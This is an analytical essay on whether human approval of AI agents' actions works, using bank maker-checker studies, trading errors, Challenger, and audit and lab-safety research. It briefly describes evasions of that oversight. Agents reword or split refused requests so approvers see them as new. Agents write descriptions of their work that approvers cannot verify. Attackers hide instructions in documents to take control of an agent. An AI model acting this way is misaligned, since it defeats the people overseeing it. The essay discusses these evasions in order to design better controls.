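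Adding a third person does not help if all three share the same misunderstanding. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them about $900 million. Its procedure required three people to approve the payment. The trial court found that all three wrongly believed one setting on the payment screen would keep the loan principal inside the bank. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Citibank lost in court in 2021 but won on appeal (*2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022).

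Citigroup's third mistake involved software warnings but no second approver. On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. The table shows what happened to the order at each of the bank's controls, based on the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority.

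| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| A pop-up with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it |
| Blocks that a trader cannot override | Stopped $248 billion |
| A final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Automatic limits in the trading software | Blocked or suspended most of the remaining orders |
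| A team covering for absent colleagues | Did not react to 284 alerts |
| A separate risk team | Its software hid all but 8 of 234 alerts, and it sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order |

The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 15 minutes after entering the order. Several European share indices fell briefly, and the bank lost $48 million. The bank's New York desk had used a firm limit on the total size of such orders since 2013, but the London desk had none.

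The pop-up resembled an approval request that lists hundreds of actions and has one button. A trader who had seen many harmless warnings had little reason to scroll through 711 more. But the final confirmation showed a single figure more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader accepted that too. A clear display is evidently not enough to stop someone who is sure the order is right.

### Does a second check weaken the first?

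People often do less when they share a task, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a two-person check, each person may count on the other. In the $81 trillion case, the employee may have typed less carefully because someone would check the entry, and the official may have checked less carefully because a colleague had already entered the figures. The reports do not show whether either of them thought this way.

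The problem can arise even when neither approver is lazy. In the earlier example of an approver who pays $2,000 for each harmful approval, a $2 examination catches 80% of harmful requests and saves an average of $8. If a second approver also catches 80%, the first approver's examination matters only for the 20% of harmful requests that the second would miss. It then saves an average of $1.60, less than its $2 cost. The same is true for the second approver, so if each assumes that the other is checking, neither has a reason to check.

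Two approvers who each catch 80% of harmful requests, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would together catch 96%. But if relying on each other lowers each one's catch rate below about 55%, the pair would catch fewer than one approver who catches 80% alone.

The bank studies give only indirect evidence of whether this happens. Brown and colleagues looked for signs that loan officers contributed less when someone would check their ratings, such as answering "average" to more of the seven questions. They found no reliable difference. The measure is crude, but the result suggests that the check made officers less candid rather than less active. At Berg's bank, the risk managers' contribution outweighed any slackening by loan officers. The results of the Chinese reform are consistent with responsibility diffusing in groups, since ratings improved once individuals had to answer for them. None of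 these studies compared one checker with two.

A deployer that wants two approvals can reduce the problem by giving each approver a different question. For the deletion of old orders, one approver could compare the archive with the database, and the other could ask the user what "old" meant. Neither could rely on the other's work, and if something went wrong, the deployer could see from the log which approver had answered their question badly. This also protects against a shared misunderstanding like the one in the Revlon case, provided they use different sources.

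### From loan officers to AI agents

An agent resembles a loan officer in that it prepares a proposal for someone else to approve. But maker-checker works in banks largely because both parties are employees.

A loan officer who hides a problem risks having a successor find it, but an agent has no career, so that threat can't change what it proposes. An agent also has no bonus to protect, so it lacks the loan officers' motive for inflating ratings, though training that rewards approval could have a similar effect. The deployer can therefore reward or blame only the approver.

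The protection against fraud also largely disappears when the person who instructs the agent approves its requests. A developer who wants to copy customer records can tell the agent to do it and then approve the request. A bank would not let one employee both request and approve a transaction, and a deployer that worries about fraud needs an approver who did not set the task. Outside attackers also benefit, because if they take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a document, they have to get past only one person.

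Rotation might still work on approvers. A developer an hour into a session may be as reluctant to question their own earlier approvals as a loan officer in the second year with a client is to report bad news. A colleague who takes over the session has no earlier approvals of their own to defend. The Argentine officers became more honest because they expected a successor, so a deployer might need to hand over only some long sessions, as long as developers didn't know in advance which ones. The colleague would need time to learn what the user wanted, and nobody has tested rotation on people who approve agents' actions.

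Bank approvers handle far fewer requests than approvers of an agent's actions. At the Swiss banks, 57 credit officers handled the 8,188 ratings that needed approval between 2006 and 2013, an average of about 144 each. An approver of an agent's actions may see that many requests in a day. The bank in Berg's study sent only 11% of its mortgage applications to a risk manager, who usually took a day or two to answer. His results therefore support a careful second look at a small number of risky actions, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a person has to answer a prompt every minute.

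Agents also write the descriptions that approvers read. The Swiss loan officers inflated the parts of a rating that checkers could not verify, and an agent's statement that it has archived all the old orders is just as hard to verify from the approval screen. Even if the agent is only mistaken, an approver who can't see the archive can't catch the error. Berg's risk managers had the applicant's documents, and the third employee at Citigroup had the account balances. An approver needs similar evidence that the agent did not write, such as a row count taken directly from the database.

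The lesson about repeated attempts from the scoring program applies to agents almost unchanged. After a refusal, an agent can reword the request or split it into smaller steps and try again, much faster than a loan officer can. An approver who sees only the latest version may mistake it for a new and reasonable request. A deployer should keep a record of every attempt and show the earlier refusals next to the new request.

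The risk manager's independence is the hardest condition to reproduce. A developer who approves their own agent's actions wants the task finished, much as a loan officer paid by volume wants the loan approved. Berg's evidence supports using an approver whose pay does not depend on finished tasks and who is held responsible for harm. In most companies, that approver would have to come from outside the project, at least for irreversible actions.

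Such an approver might refuse too much. Berg's bank dealt with this through an informal commitment that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications. A deployer could likewise expect an approver to refuse no more than 30 requests in 1,000. If 5 of those 1,000 are harmful, the approver can refuse all 5 but can't refuse everything to be safe. The deployer would have to lift the limit if the agent started to misbehave, because an agent under an attacker's control could make more than 30 harmful requests in an hour.

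## When compliance work becomes ceremony

Banks eventually learn which loans went bad, so they have some reason to care whether a second signature improves decisions. Many organisations never get such feedback about their controls, but they still have good reasons to keep them, because regulators, courts and customers often ask whether a company has a safeguard and few of them can tell whether it catches anything.

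Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal procedure and what its staff do. If a company wants human approval mainly to have a record to show, an approver who rubber-stamps every request provides nearly everything the company needs.

### Why organisations keep controls that nobody tests

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt departments, plans and rules also because society expects them. The usual explanation was that these structures make work more efficient, but research kept finding that staff did not follow them closely. An organisation that meets society's expectations finds it easier to attract money and support, whether or not the structures improve its work.

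One example is the No Smoking sign, which helps protect a company against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Another is the economic analysis of a plan that nobody reads or believes. The analysis reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can cite it as proof that they were prudent. A log of approvals could serve the same purpose after an agent deletes the wrong table.

An organisation in this position has reason not to inspect its own controls too closely, because it might find that they don't work. Meyer and Rowan argue that such organisations count activity instead of results, as when a hospital tracks treatments and ignores cure rates. A deployer that publishes the number of human approvals but has never measured a catch rate would fit this description. Staff also assume that their colleagues do their jobs properly, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence.

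Nobody in this account has to be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan think that trust may even be the best way to get people to make an effort, and they take no position on whether loosely controlled organisations do worse overall. Their paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but they predict that ceremony will be more common where outsiders can't easily judge results. For example, it is much harder to judge a school's teaching from a graduate than to judge a car by inspecting it. By the same reasoning, approving changes to a live website should be less ceremonial than approving deletions from old records.

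### What judges and auditors accept as proof

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American employers set up grievance procedures, equal-opportunity offices and anti-discrimination policies, although the statutes did not explicitly require any particular structure. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that the employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little clout, or when the case depended on something the court could not observe, such as the employer's intent.

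*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges accepted these structures without scrutiny. The pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favourable to employees. These are correlations, though. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the grievance procedure only to support the decision, and some employers with a procedure may have discriminated less.

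Krieger and colleagues also summarise research on which structures worked. Many companies appointed equal-opportunity officers but gave them no real authority to change how managers behaved. Diversity training, one of the most common measures, did little for women and minorities. Companies that had to answer to the government for meeting hiring and promotion targets by a deadline did increase their number of women and minority managers. This suggests that authority and a measurable goal matter more for compliance staff than an office and a title.

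It is as hard to tell afterwards whether an approver examined a request as it is to tell what an employer intended. Legal duties give companies a reason to keep approval logs. If courts came to treat those logs as they treated grievance procedures, a deployer could reduce its legal risk by keeping them, even if its approvers caught no more bad requests.

Auditors have a similar problem, because they can't repeat all the work they are asked to vouch for. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied how auditing in Britain spread in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. He argues that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures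 outsiders but gives them little information about quality.

Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. One is decoupling, where the audit paperwork has little connection with the real work. The other is that the paperwork displaces the work, as when an approver spends so long writing justifications for the log that they have no time left to open the files. Power's book interprets a broad trend and does not measure how often audits fail. Its argument still fits approval logs well, because an auditor can confirm in seconds that each action has a named approver but may need an hour to find out whether the approver was right.

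### How exceptions became normal at NASA

A control can also fail when people follow the procedure. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews to trace how engineers had judged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, since the early flights.

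The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the seals. When engineers found erosion on a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the risk. Later flights also came back with damaged seals. Each safe return made the damage look more normal, and NASA accepted more of it in the formal reviews before each launch. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the safety rules while their idea of an acceptable risk gradually changed. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

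On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather would stiffen the seals. They advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked in private, and a senior executive told the vice-president of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Thiokol reversed its advice and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Vaughan's study covers a single organisation, so it can't show how common this drift is, but it explains in unusual detail how careful people can approve something dangerous.

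Such drift is easy because a small exception can go unpunished many times in a row. Suppose a team starts letting its agent delete old records without comparing the archive with the database, and each deletion has a 2% chance of losing something important. The team has a 67% chance of getting through 20 deletions without a loss. Those 20 successes will feel like proof that the comparison was unnecessary, although they are statistically compatible with a loss rate as high as 14%. Some losses may also have gone unnoticed, because nobody has checked the archives.

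Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts usually work, so developers have little reason to drop them. If a developer then writes a standing rule that lets the agent run similar commands without asking, the shortcut becomes official policy.

An auditor who compares practice with the written rule would miss this, because the team may have changed the rule to match the practice. The auditor would learn more by comparing today's rule with last year's and asking what evidence justified each relaxation. Twenty deletions without a problem are weak evidence that a relaxed rule is safe.

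### Auditors chosen by the plants they inspected

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether different incentives could make a largely ceremonial check work. Since 1996, a court had required the state's industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent its report to the state regulator.

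The audit system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone whose reports were inaccurate. But according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

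The trial covered 473 plants over two years. A random 233 of them joined a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Independent experts repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, and auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

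The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The clearest sign of false reporting is the share of readings that fell just below the legal limit. The table compares the auditors' reports with the repeat measurements for soot and other particles from chimneys.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
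| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, from a central fund | 39% | 14% |

According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, when 59% actually did. They therefore reported at most about one violator in eight. Across pollutants, 29% of the old system's reports wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

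The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction in emissions at 28%. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more accurate under the new one, which rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. This comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. The new fee was almost twice what plants usually paid, so auditors could afford to do the tests. They also faced repeat checks and no longer depended on the plant for future business. A deployer that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

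In another part of the trial, a random half of a larger group of plants received about 3.1 government inspections a year instead of 1.4. The regulator cited those plants for violations more than twice as often, but serious penalties, such as closure or cutting off a plant's electricity, did not rise reliably. In preliminary results, pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, though the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.26 to a rise of 0.06. Duflo and colleagues think the effect was weak because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. The estimate is too uncertain to prove that extra inspections worked less well than better audits, but the trial shows that a control can produce many more warnings with few additional consequences.

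### How staff made safety rules work in laboratories

Formal rules may often turn into ceremony, but some organisations must still get useful results from them. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes how an American university with more than 500 laboratories, which it calls Eastern University, tried to do so. A team of researchers observed the university between 2001 and 2007.

In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. The university had never had a toxic spill or a radioactive leak, and both it and the EPA considered all but one of the violations minor. The EPA's main complaint was that nobody could tell who was responsible for what. Some laboratories had no accidents but could not show what they did to prevent them. Eastern got into trouble because it lacked structure, not because of any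 known harm, which supports Meyer and Rowan's claim that outsiders reward visible procedure.

Eastern agreed to create a safety management system and hired coordinators to inspect the laboratories. The coordinators soon found that the official checklist was little help. For one item, they had to check whether researchers stored chemicals "appropriately when not in use", with no definition of "appropriately" or "not in use". A coordinator could have ticked the box anyway, and the file would have looked complete.

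Instead, the coordinators met every week and investigated questions together, such as what researchers could safely pour down the sink. Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement would purify whatever they poured away. The coordinators talked to scientists and maintenance staff, studied building plans, and learned that this was true in only some buildings. Renovations had disconnected other buildings from their treatment tanks, but scientists who moved laboratories had kept their old habits. The coordinators had stickers put above sinks across the university, listing 11 categories of waste that were safe to pour away.

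Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. The coordinators accepted that no rule would fit every laboratory exactly, and used their relationships across the university to keep practice close to the rules. Huising and Silbey identify three conditions that made this possible: the coordinators expected the EPA to return, they had plenty of unscheduled time, and their managers let them decide how to work. An approver with a long queue and a throughput target doesn't have that time or that freedom.

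The EPA returned in the seventh year and declared the university compliant, which is some evidence that the system worked. But Eastern had no serious accidents before the reform either, so the researchers could not show that it prevented any. Eastern's leaders were also unusually committed to safety, and the study had no comparison university.

Eastern complicates the simplest lesson from Gujarat, that inspectors should not depend on the people they inspect. Eastern's coordinators reported to the heads of the departments whose laboratories they checked, but the scientists had a strong interest in having them find problems before the city inspector did. The inspector had recently emptied a building because its corridors were blocked, and a sudden closure could ruin experiments. In Gujarat, a plant risked a penalty if its report was honest and usually escaped one if the report was false. The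 reporting line matters most when the approver's boss would rather not know about a problem.

### An approval for the boss's project

Suppose a retailer promises its business customers that a person approves every deletion its AI agents make. The approver is a database administrator who reports to the manager in charge of moving the shop to a new database. The move can't continue until the agent has deleted the old orders.

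The agent's request arrives at four o'clock on a Friday. The administrator notices that it doesn't include the archive's contents. She can't open the archive, and the team that could give her access has gone home. Her manager messages twice to ask whether she has approved the request yet. She clicks yes at ten to five. The software records her name, the time and the query, and the agent deletes 42 orders, although the archive contains only part of one order.

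A few months later, an outside auditor picks 25 of the year's deletions and finds a named approver for each. The retailer passes the audit and shows the result to a customer, who renews a contract. The manager finished on time and the administrator avoided an argument. The approval was useful to all of them, even though it could not have caught the mistake.

In Tech Policy Press, Spatola calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater" and warns that policymakers may mistake a person's presence for judgement. The administrator showed good judgement by noticing the missing information, but she had no way to follow it up and no reason to accept the consequences of refusing.

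Her reporting line changes those consequences. In the earlier example about blame, a refusal cost the approver $5 and a harmful approval cost $250 on average, so the threshold for refusing was a 2% chance of harm. But the administrator's manager decides her bonus. If she expects refusing on that Friday to cost her $60, she will approve anything she thinks is less than 24% likely to be harmful. Having someone outside the project decide her bonus could return the threshold to about 2%.

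Independence alone would not have saved the orders. An approver from the security department would have seen the same screen, had no access to the archive, and might have known less about the database. The coordinators at Eastern spent several weeks collecting information on each unsafe practice before they settled on a rule. An outside approver also needs access to the records and time to learn how the project works, or the retailer's approvals will remain a formality handled by a different department.

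Besides separating the approver from the project, the retailer could follow Gujarat by picking an approver at random from a trained pool, paying the pool from a central budget, and having an expert re-examine a fifth of the decisions. The auditor could also compare 20 archives with backups of the database, as well as looking for names. That check would have an 88% chance of finding at least one incomplete archive if one in ten were incomplete, but only an 18% chance if one in 100 were.

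Planted test items work better for such rare faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a till to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. In Gujarat, that would have meant asking factories to pollute more, so they repeated measurements instead. A deployer can plant faulty requests without causing harm, so it can use both methods.

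### Signs of decoupling

An approval step is probably ceremonial if approvers never refuse, if they can't stop the work, or if nothing happens when they refuse. The table lists these and other signs alongside evidence that would count against decoupling.

| What to examine | Points to decoupling | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | None over thousands of requests | Approvers refuse planted faults and accept most harmless requests |
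| Power to stop work | The waiting manager can overrule a refusal | The action stays blocked until someone outside the project reviews it |
| Follow-up | The same request comes back unchanged and another approver accepts it | Someone fixes the cause, and similar faults become rarer |
| Access to evidence | Approvers see only the agent's description | Approvers can open the records and find faults the description left out |
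| Reporting line | The waiting manager decides the approver's pay | The approver's manager gains nothing from a quick yes |
| Figures for senior managers | Number of approvals recorded | Catch rates, false refusals and results of repeat checks |

A lack of refusals means little in a small sample. If 5 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, a run of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none, so even a perfect approver might have nothing to refuse. For a run of 1,000, the chance is less than 1%. An approver who accepts all 1,000 has almost certainly approved a harmful one, unless the agent is safer than the deployer thinks.

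Approval can be ceremonial even when approvers refuse some requests. An approver may turn down badly worded requests from junior colleagues and accept everything from the manager who decides their bonus. Comparing refusals of similar requests on urgent and ordinary projects can help detect this. If approvers catch planted faults on ordinary projects but miss the same kinds of fault when a manager is waiting, pressure is a more likely explanation than a lack of skill.

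The approver's power to stop work is also easy to test. The deployer can plant a faulty request in an urgent project, without warning the approver or the manager, and see what happens if the approver refuses it. The manager may ask what is wrong and have it fixed, or may get someone else to approve the request. Someone senior to the manager has to order the test, because a manager who wants the project finished has little reason to order it.
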